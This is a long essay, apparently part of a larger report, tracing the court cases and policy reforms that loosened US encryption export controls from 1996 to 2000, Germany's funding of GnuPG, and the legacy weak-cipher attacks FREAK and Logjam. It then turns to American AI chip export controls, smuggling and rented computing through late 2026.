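Karn's case came first, and Judge Richey ruled against him on 22 March 1996 in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996). He dismissed the complaint that officials had treated the disk and the book inconsistently, because the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the Munitions List. On free speech, he assumed, without deciding, that source code was protected, and turned to the government's reason for restricting it. American courts presume that a rule aimed at the content of speech is invalid. But under a test from the 1968 case of a man who burned his draft card, a rule with some other aim survives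 if it serves an important government interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

Richey put the disk rule in the lenient class because officials objected to foreigners encrypting their messages, not to the ideas in the code. Karn had argued that the restriction achieved nothing, since the code was already available abroad. Richey refused to examine that argument because he held that weighing harm to national security was the President's job. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn accepted that using the book took more time and effort.

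Daniel Bernstein's case had the opposite outcome. He wrote Snuffle, a short encryption program, partly to make a political point about the export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which condense any input into a short string of fixed length, and Snuffle turned a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence for the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued.

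Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and, after the Commerce Department took over the export rules, again on 25 August 1997. She held that the new rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that her order barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed.

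Fletcher (1999) wrote the opinion in the appeal, *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, for a two-to-one majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the opinion, issued on 6 May, she first considered whether source code is expression. Cryptographers had testified that they use it as mathematicians use equations, to state a method precisely enough for colleagues to test. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, but argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer act without telling its user anything.

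Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers write it partly for one another to read. She also thought the argument went too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands, and speech should not lose its protection just because a machine could act on it.

The majority then considered whether the licence system had enough safeguards. American courts distrust any scheme that lets an official forbid speech at his own discretion. They require at least a short, fixed deadline for the decision and prompt judicial review. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests". It had 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Courts could not review the final decision. The majority found that these defects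 made the scheme unconstitutional, whatever the government's purpose.

Judge Thomas Nelson disagreed. He saw the export of encryption code mainly as conduct, like shipping a tool. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use code to communicate, but said most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt something and never read it. He therefore thought Bernstein could challenge the rule as it applied to his own work but could not have the whole rule struck down. Judge Myron Bright, the second vote in the majority, acknowledged that Nelson had a point and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

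Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but the electronic text would need a licence if it included controlled software. A district court rejected his challenge in 1998 on the ground that encryption code is "inherently functional", which was close to Nelson's reasoning.

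The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision on 4 April 2000. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and concluded that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that judges should consider what code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it, but the record did not settle either point.

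### What the courts left standing

Patel's 1997 decision for Bernstein did not bind other courts, because it came from a district court, and Patel had suspended the order that would have given it practical force. People still often cite Bernstein's victory as evidence that the courts struck down the encryption controls, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls the decision the leading case on encryption and free speech.

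The Ninth Circuit's decision would have bound every federal trial court in its region if it had stood. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), published the following week, warned that it was a "huge 'if'" whether the ruling would remain the law. On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the decision, Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, announced that a larger group of the court's judges would rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. A withdrawn opinion is not precedent, although lawyers can still borrow its reasoning.

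That rehearing never produced a ruling on the merits. The government changed its rules in January 2000, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein challenged the amended rules in 2002. Government lawyers told the court they would not enforce several of the disputed provisions against him. Patel dismissed the case in October 2003 but left him free to return if officials made a concrete threat.

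Karn's case also ended without a constitutional ruling from a higher court. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit returned it to the trial court on 21 January because the Commerce Department had just replaced the rule in dispute. Richey died that March. In *Karn v. United States Department of State* (February 1999), his successor at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called for a hearing only on whether the disk and the book differed materially as a means of producing a working program. The new rules made the answer unnecessary. Karn recounts in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he agreed to let the court dismiss the suit as moot, and writes that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

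Karn added that two appeals courts had now held source code to be protected speech, but by then only one of those holdings was still in force. That holding, from Junger's case, is binding within the Sixth Circuit, although it establishes only that source code has some protection as speech. The court did not strike down any regulation. It told the trial judge to decide whether Junger was entitled to challenge the amended rules as a whole, and then to consider those rules.

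| Case | Best result for the challenger | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| Karn | Order for a hearing on book and disk, February 1999 | Dismissed as moot after the January 2000 rules |
| Bernstein | Ninth Circuit panel finds the licence system unconstitutional, May 1999 | Opinion withdrawn September 1999; case dismissed October 2003 |
| Junger | Sixth Circuit holds source code protected, April 2000 | Holding stands; returned to the trial court with no rule struck down |

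Even the withdrawn Bernstein opinion was narrow. The court said that much software is surely not expressive and took no position on object code, so the opinion would not have settled whether a model's weights are speech. The court also objected partly to the licensing procedure, so a system with firm deadlines, clear criteria and access to a judge might have passed.

The lawsuits probably still had some influence. When the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, it faced a rehearing in one case, a hearing in another whose facts were awkward for it, and a pending appeal in the third. But no final judgment forced the change, which was part of a wider reform that also had commercial causes.

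### From permission to notice

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let anyone publish encryption source code on the internet without a licence or prior review. The code had to be publicly available, and the publisher could not require a fee or royalty from those who built commercial products with it. The publisher also had to e-mail the bureau a copy of the code or its web address by the time the code went online.

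Knowingly sending the code to an embargoed country such as Cuba or Iran remained illegal, but posting it on an open website did not count as doing so, even though people in those countries could download it. This settled the old question of what precautions an open server needed.

Replacing a licence with a notice also removed most of what the Bernstein majority had objected to, because officials could no longer refuse or delay publication and so had little discretion to abuse. The government kept a record of what people were publishing. In law, however, the code remained a controlled item that qualified for an exception. Martin noted three months later that the amended regulations still defined internet publication of encryption software as an export unless the publisher restricted foreign access.

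The government removed the remaining conditions in stages. In October 2000 it extended the exception to free programs compiled from published source code, so users no longer had to compile their own. In 2011 BIS stopped applying the EAR to these compiled programs. In 2016 it did the same for the source code, provided the publisher had sent the notice. It also stopped disqualifying code because its publisher charged a royalty on commercial products.

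In March 2021 BIS dropped the notification requirement for most published encryption code, keeping it only for "non-standard cryptography", which means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and that nobody has otherwise published. Anyone who releases source code that uses such a method must still send its web address or a copy to BIS and the NSA. People no longer have to notify the government when they post an implementation of a standard cipher or put Schneier's listings online.

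## How the cryptography controls were loosened, 1996 to 2000, and what remained

Most people who used encryption in the late 1990s got it in a commercial product rather than by compiling source code. The American government loosened its export rules for those products in steps between December 1996 and October 2000. It first offered exporters a bargain that many foreign customers distrusted, and by the end it let exporters sell encryption of any strength to almost any private buyer.

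### From key recovery to open sales

When President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department, he seemed to concede the exporters' best argument, that comparable products were available abroad, where the controls could not reach them. Under the statute behind the Commerce Department's rules, a finding of such "foreign availability" could oblige officials to grant licences or lift a control.

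*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the order that accompanied the transfer, stopped those provisions from applying to encryption. In it, Clinton declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not review the question without exposing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign supply but did not have to. The order also gave the Justice Department, which represents the police as well as the prosecutors, a vote on licence applications.

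The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they submitted a business plan for developing products with "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's help or knowledge. The bureau checked each company's progress every six months and could refuse to renew its permission. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length if the bureau approved whoever would hold the spare keys.

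Foreign governments had reason to be wary of American software. In 1997 the Swedish government was astounded to learn that its version of Lotus Notes, an American program used by members of parliament and the armed forces, had a feature that apparently made it easy for American officials to read documents (Wayner, *Germany Awards Grant for Encryption*, New York Times, 1999). In September 1998 Washington stopped requiring key-recovery plans from companies that wanted to export 56-bit encryption (White House, *Administration Updates Encryption Policy*, 1998). The concession mattered less than it would have in 1996, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit message that July.

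The more valuable concessions went to particular industries. Banks came first, then insurers, health organisations and online merchants, mostly in about 45 listed countries. But drug manufacturers did not count as health organisations, and merchants that made or distributed arms did not qualify.

| Date | What companies could newly export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 56-bit products | Key-recovery plan, reviewed every six months |
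| May 1997 | Home-banking software with keys of any length, for banks' customers worldwide | One technical review |
| July and September 1998 | Keys of any length for banks, insurers, health bodies and online merchants in about 45 countries, and for American firms' subsidiaries almost anywhere; 56-bit products almost anywhere | One technical review; no key-recovery plan |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length for non-government users almost anywhere; retail products for governments too | Technical review and, for many products, reports after export |
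| October 2000 | Non-retail products for governments in the European Union and eight other countries | Technical review, generally without a waiting period |

The White House announced the decisive change on 16 September 1999 and put it into force on 14 January 2000. A company could now ship a product to any non-government customer outside the embargoed countries 30 days after submitting a complete review request, unless officials told it otherwise. The Bureau of Export Administration said it would use the review to classify products, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". Exporters no longer had to sort their customers by industry, and key length no longer determined whether a private buyer abroad could have the product.

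### What a count of foreign products could show

Opponents of the controls had argued for years that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. The fullest evidence appeared three months before the September announcement, in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey that updated one Trusted Information Systems had kept from 1993 to 1997. The researchers posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries.

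The survey listed 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139. Germany's count had risen from 76 to 104, and Japan's had tripled to 18. At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used ciphers with longer keys than DES, the 56-bit American standard.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, the American company that had bought PGP. Anyone could check the names on the list, so these ties do not make it wrong. The short passage on quality is weaker, because Hoffman and colleagues judged a number of foreign products they had obtained over the years to be comparable to American ones on average, but published no test results. Counting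 products also gives a program with ten users the same weight as one with ten million, and Mexico's only entry in 1997 was a free program.

Officials disputed the claim of foreign availability on these grounds. Earlier in 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote in *Encryption*, a chapter of a report on its controls, that American encryption was superior on the whole and that American firms still dominated the market. Outsiders could not check the claim of superiority. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation opposed to the controls, noted that the government had blacked out the analysis of foreign systems in public copies of the classified study behind that claim. The bureau also undermined its case by conceding that few if any customers evaluated a product's cryptography before buying. They went by price, features and advertised strength. A foreign product labelled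 128-bit could therefore win a sale from a 56-bit American one even if its encryption was badly made.

Individual companies are better evidence of use than the total. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee on Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, which got into internet banking because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had cost American firms sales of much more than encryption. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that passed the traffic of a 40-bit export browser through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the American browser and replace only the encryption that Washington had weakened.

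In the 1998 financial year, the bureau approved 1,575 of 1,753 license applications, worth about $2 billion, and refused only 13. These government figures appear to show that the controls blocked few sales, but they cover only the sales for which companies applied.

### The Wassenaar compromise and France's reversal

The United States could keep strong encryption scarce abroad only if other producing countries restricted it too. Countries coordinated such restrictions through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 33 members, including Russia and most of Europe, agreed on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Each member applied the lists through its own law. Until 1998, the arrangement's "General Software Note" exempted mass-market and public-domain software from control. According to *USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet*, an article in the German online magazine Telepolis,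 an Australian campaign group had found that the United States, France, Russia, Australia and New Zealand did not apply the exemption to encryption.

In December 1998 the members reached a compromise. They lifted controls on all encryption up to 56 bits and on mass-market products up to 64. For stronger mass-market products, they replaced the old exemption with a "Cryptography Note". The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that, with the note, each country was to review exports under its own rules. But the members kept the exemption for public-domain software, which the arrangement defined as software available "without restrictions on its further distribution". That is almost the wording of the American rule on published material. The American rule excluded encryption, but Washington had not persuaded the other members to do the same.

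In May 1999, US Attorney General Janet Reno wrote to the German justice minister, Herta Däubler-Gmelin, that some Wassenaar members still did not control encryption distributed over the internet, either because it was in the public domain or because they did not control intangible exports at all. She warned that unless governments dealt with this, the internet would "render Wassenaar's controls immaterial". Hubertus Soquat, an adviser at the German Economics Ministry, would not confirm that the letter existed, but told Telepolis that controlling public-domain encryption would contradict German policy.

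The United States had already lost its most natural ally, France, which had gone further than it had by restricting the use of encryption at home as well as its export. In January 1999 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that his government would free the use of encryption, and in March it raised the maximum key length for use without authorisation from 40 bits to 128. An American special envoy, David Aaron, had been touring the major supplier countries to argue for common controls, and the Commerce Department was still reporting that most of them shared its concerns.

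### Germany pays for a free encryption program

The German cabinet adopted its encryption policy on 2 June 1999. Until then the government had only agreed, in 1997, not to legislate on encryption before the next election. In *Key Elements of Germany's Encryption Policy* (1999), the government promised not to restrict the availability of encryption in Germany and said it would "actively support the spread of secure encryption". Kuner noted in *Announcement of German Government Crypto Policy* (1999) that this continued existing practice but was the first explicit statement of it.

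Under the policy, the government also undertook to make German encryption manufacturers more competitive, calling their ability to make powerful encryption indispensable for the security of the state and the economy. Its one reservation was that strong encryption must not undermine lawful surveillance, so ministries would report on the effects after two years and the police would get help with their technical skills. German officials were still affirming these principles in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), and by then Germany also had a legal framework for hacking by the authorities.

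On 18 November 1999 the Economics Ministry put the policy into practice by funding GNU Privacy Guard (GnuPG), a free program that Werner Koch, a programmer in Düsseldorf, had written to do the same job as PGP and exchange messages with it. Anyone could use GnuPG, read its source code, change it and pass it on. The ministry granted 318,000 marks, then about $170,000, to an association of German Unix users that managed the project. Koch later gave the total as 140,000 euros, although 318,000 marks converts to about 163,000. The difference almost exactly matches German value-added tax, then 16 per cent, which may explain it.

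The money was to connect GnuPG to familiar e-mail programs such as Microsoft Outlook, give it a graphical interface and market it, according to the ministry's announcement, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Presseerklärung über Förderung des Projektes "Open Source und IT-Sicherheit"* (1999). None of it was for stronger encryption. Officials thought that German firms used too little encryption, partly because they lacked programs that were both trustworthy and easy to use. They said PGP was now an American company's commercial product, which users ultimately could not check. Anyone with the skill could inspect GnuPG, so it would be hard to hide a back door in it. The German Unix User Group's *A project to improve and commercialize GnuPG, the GNU Privacy Guard* (1999) gives a further reason from the programmers, that American export restrictions made PGP unsuitable for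 many uses abroad.

Koch had released the first version of GnuPG in December 1997 and version 1.0 in September 1999, two months before the ministry approved the grant. The money paid for a Windows version and a graphical interface, which the team presented at the CeBIT trade fair in March 2001, according to *GPA*, an account by Intevation, the firm that finished the work. Werner (2014) recalled in *GnuPG and g10code* that the grant also helped pay for maintenance and further development in 1999 and 2000, and that he then turned to the program full time.

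By 2003 the ministry had stopped direct funding because it preferred to encourage competition. In *No more financial support for GnuPG*, Koch (2003) told users that his company could do little more for the Windows version without money. He also admitted that the project had learned a lot from the grant about "how not to spend money".

It is unknown how many people took up encryption because of the grant, but the grant probably reduced the advantage that American rules had preserved for American products, which were convenient and already installed. The National Research Council had found foreign encryption programs inconvenient, and the German state spent a small sum on making one easier to use. American rules did not reach this program, which anyone could download, and the Wassenaar exemption left it free to cross borders.

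### Why Washington gave way

Officials, companies and campaigners explained the American reform differently, and the dates and documents support some of their explanations much better than others.

Of the pressures to loosen the controls, electronic commerce is the most extensively documented. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), Clinton cited the widespread legitimate use of encryption and the economic importance of the market as reasons for the transfer. The exemptions of 1997 and 1998 went to industries that needed to move money and confidential records over the internet. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), the report that announced the final reform, lists the needs of electronic commerce first among the pressures on the old policy, followed by better foreign products, the growing number of vendors and new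 ways of distributing software.

Industry lobbied partly through Congress. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most of the controls, went through five House committees in 1999, though two of them rewrote it to be much more restrictive. A similar bill cleared a Senate committee. Neither reached a floor vote, and officials said Clinton would not sign them. But the threat of legislation seems to have shaped the reform. When the administration announced its plan, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said he objected to the bills because they would abolish the review before export and the reports afterwards (White House, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999). He had asked the chairmen of two House committees for protection from the bills. The administration's plan gave up the limits on key length, which the companies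 cared about most, and kept the review and the reports.

Hamre denied that the government had sacrificed security to please the technology industry. He said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the plan and, as the largest organisation in cyberspace, needed strong encryption for its own protection. The intelligence agencies would need new tools to cope with more encrypted traffic, he said, but "we were going to have to do that anyway". The administration also asked Congress to fund an FBI centre to help police get at encrypted evidence.

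Hamre's account calls for some caution, because he was answering a news report that the White House had thrown national security overboard, and officials that day were anxious not to look defeated. Reno told reporters that the plan "substantially relaxes export controls", but when asked later in the same briefing whether it relaxed restrictions, she replied "No". Still, Hamre's account fits the intelligence officials' defence of the controls in 1996 as a way to gain time, and by 1999 they had gained three more years.

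Foreign supply mattered more as an argument for reform than as new information. During 1999, the administration went from doubting that American firms faced serious foreign competition to citing that competition as a reason for reform. The Hoffman survey appeared in between, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* later described it as "arguably leading to changes". But the bureau had already cited the earlier count of 656 products while dismissing the problem, so an increase of 149 in eighteen months can't have settled the question.

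In one clear case, other governments' policy changed the American rules. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration noted that companies feared the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and certain friendly countries, and promised that American exporters would not suffer if it did. The EU adopted such an authorisation in June. The White House announced its response on 17 July, and the Bureau put it into force in October. The response covered the EU's members and eight other countries. These eight were the countries named in the European authorisation, except for the United States itself and Canada, which the American controls had always exempted.

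Litigation explains little about why the government loosened its rules for commercial products. It had been relaxing them for more than two years when the appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, and the Department of Justice told exporters to keep obeying them while it considered an appeal. The lawsuits are more relevant to the rules for source code, where officials changed their minds very late. In an interview with Wayner in November 1999, William Reinsch, who ran the export controls at the Commerce Department, called source code more dangerous than finished software because it was so easy to modify. Ten weeks later, his bureau let anyone publish it after sending a notice.

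Around that time, companies and privacy groups attacked the draft rules, Sun and Apple were publishing the source code of large parts of their operating systems, the courts were preparing to rehear Bernstein's case, and Germany funded GnuPG. The bureau said it wanted to take account of open-source development, but it did not mention the German grant in its rule. The grant came two months after the White House had announced the main reform, so it cannot have caused the liberalization as a whole, though Germany's example may have added to the pressure over source code.

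On this evidence, commercial demand was the main reason the controls were loosened, and companies could credibly threaten action by Congress. The security agencies then stopped resisting because they now valued other methods more than limits on key length. The courts probably influenced the treatment of published code. Other governments made the old policy less effective, but only the European authorisation of 2000 can be matched to a specific American change.

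### The controls that survived

Some controls remained after 2000. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List, and the embargoes on seven countries, including Iran, Cuba and North Korea, continued. Companies still had to submit most new products for review, report many of their exports afterwards, and get a licence to sell non-retail products to most governments. When asked in 1999 why government sales would still need licences, Commerce Secretary William Daley mentioned foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it".

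The surviving rules served a different purpose from the old ones. Hamre said the government wanted the reports so it would know which products people were using and where, and could develop tools to deal with them. Such a rule can help an intelligence agency even if it never stops a sale. The controls lasted at least until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), which revised the procedures for review and reporting.

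The weak encryption that the old rules had required also outlasted them. The rules had limited cipher keys to 40 bits. They had also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that a browser and a web server use to agree on a secret. Programmers had built these export-grade options into the protocol for secure web connections so that American servers could connect with browsers sold abroad. After 2000 there was no legal reason to keep the options, but many servers still accepted them.

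In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption, and the server would reply with a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted this key although they had not asked for it. The attacker could break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker who had broken it could read or alter many connections. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable at the time. The websites of the White House and the NSA were among those affected.

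Two months later David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself and the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Most of the work of breaking that version depends only on the prime number that the two parties openly choose, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4 per cent of those offering secure connections were vulnerable. That figure counts the domains that would have accepted a weak key, not those that anyone attacked. Users of the vulnerable sites were exposed wherever they lived, including in the United States.

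## Chip controls from October 2022 to December 2026

In 1996 the National Research Council judged that officials could contain exports of encryption hardware more easily than exports of software. The American controls on AI chips depend on that advantage. BIS introduced them on 7 October 2022 by requiring licences to export advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The government has since tightened the rules several times and relaxed them twice. Chinese companies have kept using restricted chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad, so the rules alone do not show how scarce computing is in China.

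### What counts as a restricted chip

In October 2022 BIS set two numerical limits to separate AI chips from ordinary ones, much as the 40-bit limit had once separated weak encryption from strong. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first limit was 4,800 for computing speed, calculated as the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just above the limit. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters most in training. This was exactly the A100's speed.

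Nvidia responded by legally selling the A800 in China, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so a chip needed a licence if its score, now called total processing performance (TPP), reached 4,800. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 also needed one if it packed enough performance into each square millimetre, because buyers could otherwise have combined several small chips to replace a large one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records that BIS also blacklisted 13 entities, made up of two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, now needed a licence to send chips to any of these entities.

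The rules also cover chipmaking equipment, because restricting finished chips would achieve little for long if China could make its own. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the rules to more machines made abroad with American technology, and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A month later, after chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC were found in products from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, Huawei still depends on manufacturing processes several years behind the best.

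### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its total processing performance is rated at about 2,400, against roughly 15,800 for the H100, but its fast memory suits it to inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales by telling Nvidia privately that it needed a licence, the method BIS later used on Anthropic's models. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, praised the ban as a step against stockpiling. The administration reversed the ban in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

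President Trump went further in December 2025 and offered to allow sales of the H200 to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. The rule implementing the offer appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Until then, officials had refused such licences by default. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip's processing score is below 21,000 and the exporter meets several conditions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and Chinese orders may not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export.

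The testing requirement also lets the government collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, so the government can charge a tariff on them. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25 per cent tariff among the terms of sale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the decision as a move from strict exclusion to "managed access" and says it raised immediate doubts about enforcement.

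The policy was still in place in late 2026, but it is unclear how many H200s Nvidia has sold under it. Hart (2026) reported in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences existed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still off limits to Chinese companies.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a country that can import them freely, then send them on to China. The final buyers run little legal risk. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, an account of a Financial Times investigation, cites lawyers who say that receiving and reselling restricted chips is legal in China if border tariffs are paid. The same account estimates that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in the three months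 before the H20 returned. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report by the Washington research institute CNAS, describes a single $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server.

The most systematic estimate of chip smuggling to China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which converts chips of every kind into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match their performance. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected shipments, Epoch AI puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the low end close to a fifth.

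Trade statistics also suggest this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ, but a sixfold gap is unusual.

Renting was harder to police because the earlier rules mainly covered who received a chip, and much less who used it over the internet. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023. But a data centre with no Chinese owner could import Nvidia's chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory.

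In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with Nvidia GB300s, which belong to the Blackwell generation. In the same statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said the company had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

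Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end roughly equals Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, and the high end would be several times the computing power of all the chips inside China.

### The rule of November 2026

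The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the rental route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The rule also treats a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text.

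Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s, so the new threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's newest chips. That many chips could run a sizeable business service, but the clusters that train leading models are far larger. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, but that would suit inference better than training, because chips must exchange data constantly during training.

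The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after buying its chips. Operators that already supplied significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule is not a ban, since BIS will decide applications case by case. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. This exemption will be hard to police because a chip that ranks videos can often train a language model too.

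Five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need licences for advanced chips even when no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with American parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to most countries and controlled some model weights. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier rental arrangements, so disputes over past deals are likely.

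Congress may put some of this into statute, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than a regulation. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented computing under export control. Other proposals include the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales; the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where exported chips are; and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

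The first reports of the rule's effects came within a week. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot, who said the company usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This is a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources, and the rule allows for licences, but it suggests that a leading Chinese developer relies heavily on chips outside China.

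The delays described in the same report are hard to attribute to one policy. Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' growing success in blocking distillation, which is unrelated to chips. The source thought the new rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes both kinds of pressure.

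### How large the gap is

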